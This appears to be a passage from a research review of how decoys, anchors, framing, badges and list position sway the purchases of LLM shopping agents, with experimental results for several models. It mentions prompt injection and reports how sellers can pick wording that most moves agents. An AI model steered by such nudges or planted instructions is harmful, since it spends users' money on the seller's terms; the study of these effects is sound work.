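# Anchoring, decoys and framing effects in the decisions of browsing agents

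## How a browsing agent chooses, and when a choice counts as biased

A browsing agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and choosing for a user. If a user asks for headphones, the agent searches a shop, compares the products it finds and picks one. Some agents also pay. When people shop online, their choices depend partly on things that have little to do with the product itself, such as an extra model that hardly anyone buys, a crossed-out price or the wording of a return rate. Behavioural economists call the way options are arranged, described and presented *choice architecture*. A *nudge* is a change in choice architecture, such as listing a shop's own brand first, that steers choice without removing options or changing incentives much.

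In *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) build an economic model of a shopping platform in which people who compare products themselves give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality, while an AI agent that selects for them picks the product with the highest true utility. Their conclusions about prices and profits under delegation depend on this undistorted agent, which they assumed and did not test. Whether real agents come close to it has to be tested empirically.

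Companies already sell such agents. In Google's Chrome browser, the auto browse feature uses the company's Gemini model to carry out tasks on websites. According to Google's *The new era of browsing*, it can look for items that resemble those in a photograph, put them in a cart within a budget and apply discount codes. Google first limited it to its two most expensive subscription plans, then opened it to a cheaper one in the United States and India in December 2026, according to McNeal (2026) in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI announced a way for ChatGPT's agents to pay by card. Three weeks later, it began extending the service from Pro subscribers to Plus subscribers with American Express cards, according to Apetrei (2026) in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*. Amazon's Buy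 for Me service purchases select products from other brands' websites, though Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its own site.

AI assistants still account for a small share of retailers' web traffic, less than 1% according to an analysis by the consultancy Bain cited in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026).

### From instruction to purchase

*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that most browsing agents share: a language model that interprets the instruction and the page, a memory of what has happened so far, and tools for clicking, typing and scrolling. When a user types "buy a good pair of headphones", the agent plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and revises the plan, repeating this loop until it judges the task complete.

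Browsing agents receive web pages in a somewhat different form from the one people see, and that form affects which nudges can reach them. In one common design, software takes the page's HTML, or the tree of elements that the browser builds from it, removes what the agent does not need, and passes on the text, buttons and links. Other agents receive a screenshot. A red discount badge is still red in a screenshot, but in the reduced HTML it may survive only as the words "Save 20%". The line through an old price may also vanish when software reduces a page to text, leaving two unmarked prices side by side.

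The model then compares the products, normally without computing an explicit score for each. It generates text, often some reasoning followed by an action such as clicking a particular link. It usually samples this text partly at random, so the same page can lead to different purchases on different runs. Researchers therefore describe an agent's choice as a probability.

An episode also involves more than one choice. A prompt in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a paper on how far shopping agents should go without asking, lists the stages of a delegated purchase as recommend, shortlist, cart, checkout and purchase. A nudge can act at any of these stages, and an early one may matter most, since the agent cannot later choose a product that never reached the shortlist.

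Most current services stop before payment. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that Gemini may hand the task back so that the user can finalise a payment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that users of ChatGPT Wallet review the items, the total and the card, then approve the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. This kind of review should catch a wrong item or an overcharge, but it is a weaker guard against a nudge, because the user approves the agent's pick without necessarily seeing the alternatives as the agent saw them. Defences against prompt injection, the attack in which a page carries malicious instructions for the agent, are not much help either, because a nudge such as a crossed-out price contains no instruction to filter out.

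### Decoys, anchors and frames

Suppose a web shop offers two pairs of headphones that differ only in price and battery life. Pair A costs $60 and runs for 20 hours. Pair B costs $100 and runs for 40. The shop then adds pair D, which costs $110 and runs for 35 hours. D costs more than B and runs for less time, so a shopper who can buy B has no reason to buy D, but D runs longer than A. D is a *decoy*, an added option that is worse than one existing option in every respect but not worse than the other in every respect. B, the option that is better than the decoy in every respect, is the *target*, and A is the *competitor*. If B's share of choices rises when D is added, economists call the increase an *attraction effect*.

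Retailers have a favourite story along these lines, and Guo and colleagues retell it. The kitchenware chain Williams-Sonoma brought out a larger, more expensive bread maker, and sales of its existing model went up although neither its price nor its quality had changed. (The new machine beat the old one on size, so strictly it was not a decoy.)

An *anchor* is a number that pulls a later judgment towards itself. On shopping pages, the usual candidate is a *reference price*, which is shown for comparison with the selling price. Gebreegziabher and colleagues built an imitation of Amazon for their tests, in which one listing offered Bluetooth headphones at $89.99, down from $107.99. The $107.99 has worked as an anchor if it makes $89.99 look cheaper than it would alone.

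*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) defines a framing effect as a change in decision when the same choice is described differently. In *gain-loss framing*, one description presents an outcome as what people keep and the other as what they lose. For example, a product page might say "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" or "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", and a reader can work out either fact from the other. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) uses this pair in its experiments.

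### Four standards of consistent choice

Any of these shifts counts as a bias only if it breaks a rule. P(x | S) is the probability that the agent picks option x when the page offers the set of options S. Four rules from choice theory matter for shopping pages.

- *Dominance.* Never pick an option if another one on offer is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. If a beats b in this way and both are in S, then P(b | S) = 0.
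- *Regularity.* Adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing an option already there. For any x in S and any new option z, P(x | S ∪ {z}) ≤ P(x | S).
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The odds between two options do not depend on which other options are on offer: P(x | S ∪ {z}) / P(y | S ∪ {z}) = P(x | S) / P(y | S).
- *Invariance to description.* Two descriptions d₁ and d₂ of the same facts lead to the same choices: P(x | S, d₁) = P(x | S, d₂).

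The same choices can satisfy one rule and break another. Suppose an agent chooses A and B half the time each before the decoy, D, is added. If the split then becomes 40% for A, 60% for B and 0% for D, B's share has risen, which breaks regularity, and the odds between A and B have changed, which breaks independence. If the split is instead 30% for A, 50% for B and 20% for D, regularity holds because neither A's share nor B's has risen. Independence still fails because the ratio of B to A has gone from one to one to five to three, and every choice of D breaks dominance. If the agent never picks D, regularity requires the shares of A and B to stay exactly the same, since neither may rise and they must still add up to 100%.

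Independence is the stricter of the two rules, and sometimes it is too strict. If the shop adds pair B in a second colour, the new version will take most of its buyers from B and few from A. This changes the odds between A and B, though nobody has made a mistake. Regularity still holds in this case. It also follows from a basic model of consumer choice in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026), where an option's utility is a systematic part plus a random part, U(x) = V + ε. As long as neither part depends on what else is on the page, adding an option cannot make an old one more likely to be chosen. A breach of regularity is therefore stronger evidence of bias than a breach of independence, because random noise in the agent's choices cannot explain it.

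### Facts, and facts restated

The invariance rule applies only to descriptions of the same facts, and much of what sellers put on a page adds facts. Buecheler and colleagues call content that adds facts *information-bearing* and changes that only reword them *information-preserving*. A line such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers" is information-bearing because, if it is true, it shows that many people chose the product. So are a star rating and an honest former price, which shows that the product usually costs more. An agent that ignored such information would be a worse shopper. Swapping "9 out of 10 keep it" for "1 out of 10 returns it" is information-preserving. The swap adds no facts, so any response to it is a response to presentation alone.

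Judging whether a browsing agent's choice is biased requires separating the value of information from the effect of its presentation. Buecheler and colleagues measure how much more a shop can charge for a product with a given line of text before the agent abandons it, and they caution that this premium does not by itself show an irrational bias. The premium for a sales claim reflects both the information and its presentation, while the premium for a reworded return rate reflects only the presentation.

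A reasonable response can still be far too large. Evidence that 10,000 people bought a product may justify paying a little extra for it, but not paying any price. An agent that believes a made-up sales figure is gullible, but it has not broken the invariance rule. The remedy for gullibility is to check claims, which shoppers can sometimes do on the product page itself. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon was extending the price history on its product pages to a full year, which a shopper could use to check a crossed-out price.

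The list of options can be informative too, which complicates the decoy case. Someone who knows little about headphones cannot tell whether $100 is a good price for 40 hours of battery. Seeing D, at $110 for 35 hours, gives them some evidence that it is. Moving towards B on that evidence is ordinary learning, even though it breaks regularity.

This defence applies only when the shopper is unsure about the market. If the user has said exactly what an extra hour of battery is worth, D adds no useful information. The defence also requires D to be a fair sample of what such headphones cost, and a seller who knows that shoppers reason this way has a motive to plant a listing like D. Language models have presumably learned a lot about headphone prices during training, so a single extra listing ought to influence them less than it influences a novice, though this is only a guess about what the models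 know.

### What a vague instruction leaves open

B costs $40 more than A and runs for 20 hours longer, so a user should get B if they value an extra hour at more than $2, and A if they value it at less. The agent can't infer that value from "Buy a good pair of headphones", and more specific requests often don't include it either. Fortune (2026) reported an example from a Visa event in which a customer tells ChatGPT to find wireless headphones under $150, and both A and B meet that requirement.

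When an instruction doesn't say what the user prefers, the agent has to choose on some other basis. Gebreegziabher and colleagues point to preferences the model learned in training and to guesses from the user's history, and the page itself is another source. They tested four agents, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, on copies of six well-known websites, with instructions as bare as "Buy headphones". When the instruction contained no values or preferences, the agents leaned towards cheap products and towards popular, well-rated ones, and they tended to finish in as few steps as possible. These findings come from only 55 usable runs, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026, so current agents may have other leanings. But any agent given such an instruction needs some leaning in order to choose, and a shop can supply one by putting a "best seller" badge on a product.

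When a user's preferences are unclear, the obvious solution is for the agent to ask, but agents do not seem to be good at this yet. Wahba describes a test that Visa ran in the autumn of 2026, in which 22 agents shopped for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the shopping trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask useful questions, such as whether the television had to work for gaming.

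*Beyond expert users* (2026), a paper on shopping agents that ask questions, argues that a user's preferences are often incomplete at the outset and that the agent's questions, examples and explanations help construct them rather than discover them. If that is right, it may be impossible to say that an agent departed from what the user "really" wanted. The four standards are useful partly because they compare the agent's choices with one another, which doesn't require knowing what the user wanted. If an agent buys A when the page shows two products and B when the page also shows a decoy, and the decoy gave it no new information, then one of the two purchases was wrong for any user who is not indifferent between A and B.

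### Human-like and rational are different yardsticks

Researchers often report how closely a model's choices match people's, but whether a close match is good depends on what the model is used for. A market researcher who uses a language model in place of survey respondents wants decoys to sway the model about as often as they sway customers. Someone who sends an agent to buy headphones wants it to find the right pair, so copying human errors is a defect. An agent that makes the same choice under both wordings of a return rate would simulate people poorly but serve the shopper well.

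An agent can also be neither rational nor humanlike if it reacts to a nudge more strongly than people do or in the opposite direction. In their review of the evidence, Reusens and colleagues cite work in which language models were more susceptible to nudges than humans, but they place models' behaviour in general somewhere between human bias and economic rationality. Human results help a reader judge whether a shift of ten percentage points is large, but a shopping agent should not aim to match them.

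Consistency alone does not make an agent good. An agent that always buys the cheapest product satisfies all four standards, ties aside, but is useless to a user who needs headphones with 40 hours of battery life. Reusens and colleagues treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates a decision to another whose information and aims may differ from their own. They stress that the agent sees only a proxy for the user's preferences. The difficult case is a user who wants the agent to buy exactly what he would have bought himself. If a decoy would have swayed him, an agent that represented him perfectly would be swayed too. Most people who delegate their shopping probably want the headphones they would be content with afterwards, and don't need the agent to repeat their mistakes.

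## Measuring how far a page moves an agent's choice

To test whether a badge changes what an agent buys, researchers compare the agent's choices on two versions of a page that differ only in the badge. In the simplest design, they take two pairs of headphones with the same price, rating and battery life, put a "best seller" badge on one at random and ask the agent to pick. Because the agent's answers vary from run to run, they repeat the test many times. If the agent picks a product in 50% of runs without the badge and 65% with it, the badge has an effect of 15 percentage points.

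The random draw matters because best sellers on a real site also tend to be cheaper or better reviewed. An agent that often bought them might be responding to the price or reviews rather than the badge.

The number of runs determines how small an effect the test can detect. A share p from n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 5 points for a share of 50% and 100 runs. The difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 7 points, so an effect of 15 points is just distinguishable from chance and an effect of 5 points is not. Ten thousand runs would make the error tiny, but if every run used the same two pairs of headphones, the result might hold only for those headphones.

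### Why positions have to be swapped

Language models often favour an option because of where it appears. Suppose an agent always takes the first product on the page. It will pick the badged headphones in 100% of runs if they always come first and in 0% if they always come second, so the badge can appear to have a strong effect in either direction when it has none. Researchers deal with this by *counterbalancing*, which means giving each option each position and each treatment equally often. The badged headphones then come first in half the runs, so the agent picks them half the time.

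Counterbalancing removes the false effect, but an agent that always takes the first option then picks the badged product 50% of the time, and so does an agent that compares the two products and has no preference. To distinguish these agents, researchers have to look at the results for each position separately. The agent that always takes the first option picks the badged product in 100% of the runs where it comes first and 0% of the runs where it comes second, while the indifferent agent picks it half the time in both.

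In tests by Buecheler and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, took the first option in about 97% of trials, so its score was close to 50% for most of the sales messages. The researchers left the model out of their comparisons between models. GPT-4o favored the first option less strongly, taking it in 56.3% of trials overall and about 65% when the added text had little effect.

### The ACES mock shop

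ACES, a framework introduced in 2025 and revised since, extends the basic design to a page with eight products. Its mock web shop shows them in two rows of four. The products are real ones from Amazon, in eight categories ranging from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent gets a screenshot and a request, such as to find a good stapler for someone with no particular requirements. It buys a product by calling an add-to-cart function.

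For each run, the software shuffles the grid and randomly changes every product's price, rating and number of reviews. It also assigns three tags at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement by the platform) and a notice that only a few items remain. Since all of this varies at once, the ACES team separated the effects with a *conditional logit*, a standard statistical model of choices among several options. The model assigns each product j a utility U and turns utilities into probabilities:

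P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

Uⱼ = aⱼ + b₁·position + b₂·tags + b₃·ln(price) + b₄·rating + b₅·ln(reviews)

The sum runs over all eight products on the page. The constant aⱼ stands for the product's own appeal, and the b coefficients measure how much each feature counts. (Position and tags each have several coefficients, one for the top row, one for each tag and so on.)

The exponential of a feature's coefficient is the factor by which that feature multiplies the odds of a purchase. For GPT-4.1, the coefficient on "Overall Pick" is 0.802, so the tag multiplies the odds by exp(0.802), or about 2.23. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9. The tag raises those odds to 2.23 to 9, which is a chance of 19.9%. The same tag raises a 10% chance to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Sponsored" tag lowers a 10% chance to between 7.9% and 8.9%. The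 scarcity notice makes Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to select a product and has no clear effect on the other two models.

All three models prefer cheaper products. Their price coefficients range from −1.6 to −2.2, so a product with a small market share loses roughly 2% of its sales when its price rises by 1%. Estimates for human shoppers choosing between brands are similar.

Position effects are large and differ by model. Claude Sonnet 4 favours the middle columns, GPT-4.1 the leftmost column and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third column. All three favour the top row. Claude selects a product 4.5% of the time when it is in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it is in one of the middle places in the top row.

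Dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the price change that would have the same size of effect. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offsets a price increase of 113% with Claude Sonnet 4, 91% with GPT-4.1 and 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Overall Pick" tag offsets increases of 92%, 64% and 138% for the same models, in that order.

The position effects persisted when the team replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, so the screenshot's layout can't fully explain them. Claude's odds of choosing a product were about 7.5 times as high at the top of the list as at the bottom. Position effects in ACES also change between versions of a model, and telling the model to ignore position does not remove them.

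The ACES team also tested dominance directly, using eight listings that were identical except that one was slightly better. When that listing was 1% cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it in 9.3% of runs, compared with 1.3% when it was 5% cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4 almost always chose the cheaper listing, but when the better listing instead had a rating 0.1 higher, the model failed to choose it in 28.7% of runs. Some models identified the better offer but dismissed it, for example as a pricing error.

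The conditional logit assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds of choosing product j over product k, exp(Uⱼ − Uₖ), don't depend on any other product. A fitted conditional logit therefore can't show an attraction effect, even if the agent has one. Finding a decoy's effect requires comparing an option's share of choices with and without the decoy on the page.

### Position effects in other tests

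Other experiments found smaller position effects, or effects in a different direction. The audit in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that models chose hotels listed second to fifth only 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points less often than the hotel listed first. Position hardly affected most of the models' choices, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), the order of matched products affected the choices of 13 of the 17 models, which typically favoured the product they viewed second.

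Position can also affect which products an agent looks at before it chooses. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared 7,000 shopping sessions by five language models with field data on people. The agents searched more widely than people did, and a low rank reduced their chance of inspecting a listing less than it reduced people's. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the page. Position affected the final choice mostly when the models were set to low reasoning effort.

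These results don't support a general rule that agents favour the top of the page, but they do mean that an experiment on any other feature has to control for position, whichever positions the model favours.

### When every message wins

Percentage points are also limited because a share can't rise above 100%. When two products are otherwise equal, a very slight advantage may be enough to win almost every time. Buecheler and colleagues tested this kind of choice with two matched pairs of headphones. GPT-4o chose one pair in 99% of trials when its listing included the sentence "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing," and in 100% when the listing instead claimed that the headphones were a best seller with over 10,000 customers. Both results are so close to the maximum that they can't show whether the sales claim is much more persuasive than the serial number.

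To separate the two, the researchers made the product with the added sentence more expensive until the agent stopped preferring it. If S(g) is the share of trials in which the agent chooses that product at a price premium of g, the *price-equivalent* is the smallest premium at which the share is down to one half:

PE = inf { g : S(g) ≤ ½ }

The experiment tested eight price premiums: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12, 18 and 26%. Each premium was counterbalanced for the position of the more expensive product and for which product carried the sentence. With six product pairs and 24 trials per pair at each premium, testing one sentence took 1,152 trials. The main audit used headphones and coffee machines and ran to 113,472 trials on seven models.

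The crossing usually falls between two of the tested premiums, so it is estimated by drawing a straight line between the shares at those premiums. Suppose an agent chooses the product in 62% of trials at a premium of 8% and in 41% at 12%. The share falls 21 points between the two premiums and reaches 50% after the first 12, so the crossing lies 12/21 of the way from 8% to 12%, at about 10.3%. On a $100 product, the sentence would offset a price increase of about $10.30.

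Some sentences have no exact price-equivalent. If the agent still prefers the product at the highest premium tested, the result is only a lower bound, such as "more than 26%". If it avoids the product at equal prices, the price-equivalent is zero or less.

### What the sentences were worth

The table shows the results for headphones with GPT-4o and with Jev, a model of a different type described below.

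| Text on the product | GPT-4o: share at equal price | GPT-4o: price-equivalent | Jev: share at equal price | Jev: price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 67% | 0.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 70% | 1.3% | 50% | 0.0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 100% | 2.0% |
| Number one best seller, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 100% | 15.4% |
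| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% | 100% | 1.5% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% | 59% | 0.3% |
| Printed serial number | 99% | 2.0% | 55% | 0.2% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% | 50% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o chose the product with the added text at least 95% of the time in six conditions, but the price-equivalent of that text ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Five of the six conditions are in the table. The sixth compared the best-seller claim with a neutral sentence of similar length instead of with no sentence, and the claim's price-equivalent was 10.6%. Most of the claim's effect therefore came from its content rather than the extra words.

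Recommendations also had more effect when the experts' field matched the product. A recommendation from "coffee experts" moved GPT-4o's choice of a coffee machine by 21.6%, compared with 1.9% for one from "audio experts".

A response to gain-loss wording is harder to justify than a response to expert advice, because the gain and loss sentences report the same return rate. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the "keep it" wording 72% of the time, less often than it chose a product labeled as having only a few left. But it accepted a price premium of 22.3% for the "keep it" wording and only 1.6% for the scarcity notice. For coffee machines, the premium for the gain wording was more than 26%.

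The two measures disagree because a price-equivalent is roughly the text's effect on the agent's choice divided by the agent's sensitivity to price. In the researchers' fitted curves, each extra percentage point of price affected GPT-4o's choice about a tenth as much with the return-rate sentences as with no added text. A moderate preference for the gain wording could therefore outweigh a large price difference. It is unclear why two sentences about returns would make GPT-4o so much less sensitive to price.

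GPT-4o was not generally sensitive to rewording. It showed no preference between "25% of shoppers" and "1 in 4 shoppers", or between a rating of 4.8 out of 5 and one of 9.6 out of 10.

Other models responded differently to the return rates. The gain wording was worth a price difference of 1.6% for GPT-4o mini, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and nothing for Llama-3.3-70B, which split its choices evenly. Amazon's Nova Micro still chose the "keep it" product when it cost more than twice as much, but it barely responds to prices. When two products were identical except that one cost 80% more, it picked the more expensive one 44% of the time. Its very large price-equivalents are therefore weak evidence of how much the text affects its choices.

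High price sensitivity has the opposite effect. Claude Sonnet chose the expert-recommended headphones in 75% of trials at equal prices, yet the recommendation had a price-equivalent of only 1.6%, because the model rarely chooses a more expensive product. It chose the product marked as low in stock only 19% of the time, which suggests that the scarcity notice made it less likely to choose that product. For this reason, Buecheler and colleagues publish a profile for each model instead of ranking the models by a single number.

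They priced the first position in the same way, using identical products with no added text. Being listed first was worth 1.0% for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B.

A seller could use these measurements to choose its wording. In a separate test with GPT-4o on five pairs of headphones, the researchers measured nine sentences for each pair, picked the one with the highest price-equivalent and retested it on fresh trials. The chosen sentence was worth 13.3 percentage points more than the average of the nine. The researchers also combined claims about popularity, expert approval and scarcity, and found no sign that the claims strengthened or weakened one another, though with six product pairs they could have missed a moderate interaction.

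### A model that answers with probabilities

All these models generate text, and the near-unanimous choices at equal prices might come from having to answer in a single word. To check, Buecheler and colleagues ran the full set of sentences on Jev, a *decision model* from TypeSafe AI that outputs a probability for each option and generates no text. They counted the option with the higher probability as Jev's choice.

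Jev's choices again showed a ceiling at equal prices. It chose the product with the best-seller claim, the stronger best-seller claim or the expert recommendation in every trial, even though only the stronger claim was worth much. The expert recommendation was worth 1.5% to Jev and 19.8% to GPT-4o, and price sensitivity doesn't explain the difference because the two are about equally sensitive to price.

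The gain wording did not affect Jev's choices, but the rating scale did. Jev chose headphones rated "4.8 out of 5" over ones rated "9.6 out of 10" in only 21% of trials, while GPT-4o had no such preference. Both models therefore violated description invariance, GPT-4o with the gain wording and Jev with the rating scale.

Position strongly influenced Jev's choices. When nothing distinguished the two products, Jev always chose the first. With the strongest best-seller claim, Jev still chose the promoted product at a premium above 26% when it was listed first, but only up to 4.2% when it was listed second. The table's 15.4% figure combines both positions, so a shop that always listed the product second would see an effect close to 4.2%.

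Jev's results also depended on its input format. When the researchers gave it the same products as structured data instead of ordinary text, the value of the 10,000-customer claim rose from 2.0% to 10.8%.

### How much the percentages depend on the test

GPT-4o's price-equivalents also shift with the wording of the request. The researchers asked for a recommendation in four equivalent ways, such as "which one do you suggest?" and "which is the better pick?" The price-equivalent of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10.2% to 17.7%, and that of the gain wording from 14.0% to 19.3%. The two swapped places in the ranking under one phrasing. The four popularity claims stayed in the same order under all four phrasings, so their order is more reliable than the exact values.

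The products make an even larger difference. Across the six pairs of headphones, the value of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10.0% to more than 26%. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 10.9% to 17.1% for the pooled figure, but they warn that intervals based on six pairs may be too narrow, a problem that more trials on the same pairs would not fix.

The method treats a higher price as a disadvantage, but an agent may also read it as a sign of quality. The premium it accepts would then partly reflect a belief that expensive headphones are better. The trials with identical products don't rule this out, because an agent that can see the products are the same has no reason to infer quality from price.

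The estimate also depends on which products the agent is choosing between, which probably explains part of the gap between the audit's figures and those from ACES. ACES valued a place in the top row at 91% of the price for GPT-4.1, whereas the audit valued the first position at 1.0% for GPT-4o. The models and layouts also differ between the two studies. When two products differ only in price, GPT-4o almost always rejects the one that costs 2% more. When an agent chooses among eight different staplers, it also weighs ratings, reviews and brands, so a larger price difference is needed to cancel the advantage of a good position. A price-equivalent of 13% therefore does not mean that a real shop could charge 13% more for the same product.

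Neither experiment reproduces a whole shopping trip. ACES gives the agent a finished page of eight products and one decision to make. In the main audit, the agent reads two short text descriptions, must reply "Left" or "Right", and cannot write out its reasoning or keep looking. The result changed when Buecheler and colleagues showed the same kind of product cards in a screenshot instead. At equal prices, the model chose the first product in every trial. When prices differed by 30%, it still chose the first in 78% of trials, whereas an agent that always bought the cheaper product would have chosen the first in half.

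## Decoy options

The numbers in this first example are invented. A shop lists two pairs of headphones, one at $60 with an average of 4.0 stars and one at $90 with 4.6 stars. It then adds a third pair at $95 with 4.4 stars. The new pair costs more than the $90 pair and has a lower rating, but it has a higher rating than the $60 pair. It is therefore a decoy, with the $90 pair as its target and the $60 pair as the competitor. An agent told to buy a good pair of headphones chooses as follows.

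| Option | Price | Rating | Share without decoy | Share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | $60 | 4.0 | 60% | 45% |
| Target | $90 | 4.6 | 40% | 53% |
| Decoy | $95 | 4.4 | not on offer | 2% |

The target's share rises from 40% to 53%, which violates regularity. The odds of choosing the target over the competitor rise from 0.67 (40/60) to 1.18 (53/45), which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the odds had stayed the same, the decoy would have taken its 2% from both products in proportion to their original shares, leaving the competitor with 58.8% and the target with 39.2%.

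The decoy hardly sells, but it raises the shop's average revenue per sale from $72.00 to $76.60. Whether it hurts the user depends on how much they value a higher rating. The target costs $30 more than the competitor for an extra 0.6 stars, or $5 per tenth of a star. A user who values a tenth of a star at $3 loses $12 if the agent buys the target and $23 if it buys the decoy, so adding the decoy raises the expected loss per purchase from $4.80 to $6.82. A user who values a tenth at $8 is better off with the target, so the decoy lowers their expected loss from $10.80 to $8.52. An agent that doesn't know which of these users it is shopping for shifts toward the target for both.

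### Attraction, similarity and compromise

Suppose instead that the third pair costs $88 and has 4.5 stars, making it slightly cheaper and slightly worse than the target. People who like the target will probably like this pair about as much, so it will take most of its sales from the target. The odds then move towards the competitor. This shift away from the product that the new option resembles is called the *similarity effect*.

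Now suppose the third pair costs $130 and has 4.9 stars. Nothing on the page dominates it, but it makes the $90 pair the middle option on both price and rating. If this raises the $90 pair's share of choices relative to the $60 pair's, the result is a *compromise effect*, which the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson described in 1989. The economics paper *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the middle option must become the one people choose most often.

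*A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice* plots the options as points on a chart with price on one axis and quality on the other. The target and the competitor lie on a line of options among which a shopper is indifferent. An attraction decoy lies below that line, in the area that the target dominates but the competitor does not. A compromise decoy lies further out than the target, at the extreme.

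*DeepHalo* (2026), which introduces a neural network for predicting choices, puts such effects into a formula. The utility of option j on a page with options S is a part of its own plus parts due to the other options:

U(j | S) = v(j) + Σₖ v(j; k) + terms for pairs and larger groups of other options

A decoy effect means that v(target; decoy) is positive. A similarity effect means that v(j; k) is negative when k resembles j. In the headphone example, the decoy raises the log odds of choosing the target over the competitor by 0.57, from −0.41 to 0.16. We can't tell from the shares whether the decoy made the target more appealing or the competitor less so, because the odds depend only on the difference in appeal between them.

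The formula describes the shift but doesn't explain it. One possible explanation is that the chooser ranks the products on each attribute, adds up the ranks, and picks the product with the lowest total. Without the decoy, the competitor is first on price and second on rating, and the target is second on price and first on rating, so both total 3. The decoy comes third on price and second on rating, which pushes the competitor down to third on rating. The competitor's total rises to 4 while the target's stays at 3, so the target wins even though neither product has changed.

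The same counting doesn't explain the compromise effect. With the $130 pair on the page, the competitor ranks first and third, the $130 pair third and first, and the target second on both, so each option's ranks total 4. *Stochastic Choice* proves that a model that adds up ranks in a similar way can produce an attraction effect but never a compromise effect, because a middle option can't beat two extremes on a simple sum. A model that shows both effects must therefore be doing something other than adding up ranks, or something in addition to it.

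### How well the effect holds up in people

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto published the first evidence of the attraction effect in 1982. They compared choices between a target and a competitor with choices among those two and a decoy, which is still the standard design. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) reviews later studies that reported the effect in choices of policies, gambles and job candidates, and also in monkeys, frogs and an amoeba-like organism.

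In 2014, Frederick and colleagues, and separately Yang and Lynn, challenged the effect's practical importance after repeatedly trying to reproduce it. According to *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), the effect appeared only in stylised laboratory tests that gave the attributes as numbers, and not when people judged the options from pictures. Huber and his co-authors replied the same year that the effect can be reproduced reliably when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. Trendl and colleagues (2021) later found no attraction effect when people chose between films.

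Both sides could be right about people. Their disagreement matters for agents because the decoy effect in people is most dependable when options are described with numbers, and many agents shop under that condition. Shopping pages give prices and ratings as numbers, and an agent that receives reduced HTML gets almost nothing except numbers and words. This alone doesn't show that agents respond as people do.

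Devine and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in 3.6 million wine purchases that 755,158 loyalty-card holders made at a British grocery chain between August and October 2019. The data did not record which wines were on the shelf, so the researchers inferred that wines bought in the same shop on the same day had been on offer together. They limited the analysis to sets of 5 to 20 wines and followed 20 pairs of popular wines within them, each made up of a cheaper wine and one rated higher on the wine app Vivino. Customers leaned towards whichever wine of the pair dominated the rest of the selection, but only by about 1%, and the size of the shift depended on their wine-buying history.

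This 1% is a rough figure, partly because the wines were not assigned to shops at random. The researchers also compared each wine with the average of the others on offer, and a wine can dominate an average without dominating any single bottle. For example, a target might cost £8 and have 4.0 stars, beside one wine at £5 with 3.2 stars and another at £13 with 4.2. The target beats their average of £9 and 3.7 stars on both counts. But the £5 wine is cheaper than the target and the £13 wine has a better rating, so neither is a decoy. If many of the sets were like this, the effect of a true decoy might be larger than 1%.

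Even so, the figure is far below the 20–30% shifts in human choices that *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites to support a market model in which decoys steer AI shoppers. The laboratory numbers are probably a poor starting point for estimating what decoys cost users. A small effect can still be profitable, because an extra listing often costs the seller little. The British consumer group Which? argues that decoy offers from communications providers can lead people to buy more than they need, and it wants the regulator, Ofcom, to challenge the firms that use them.

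### Decoys and agents that operate a computer

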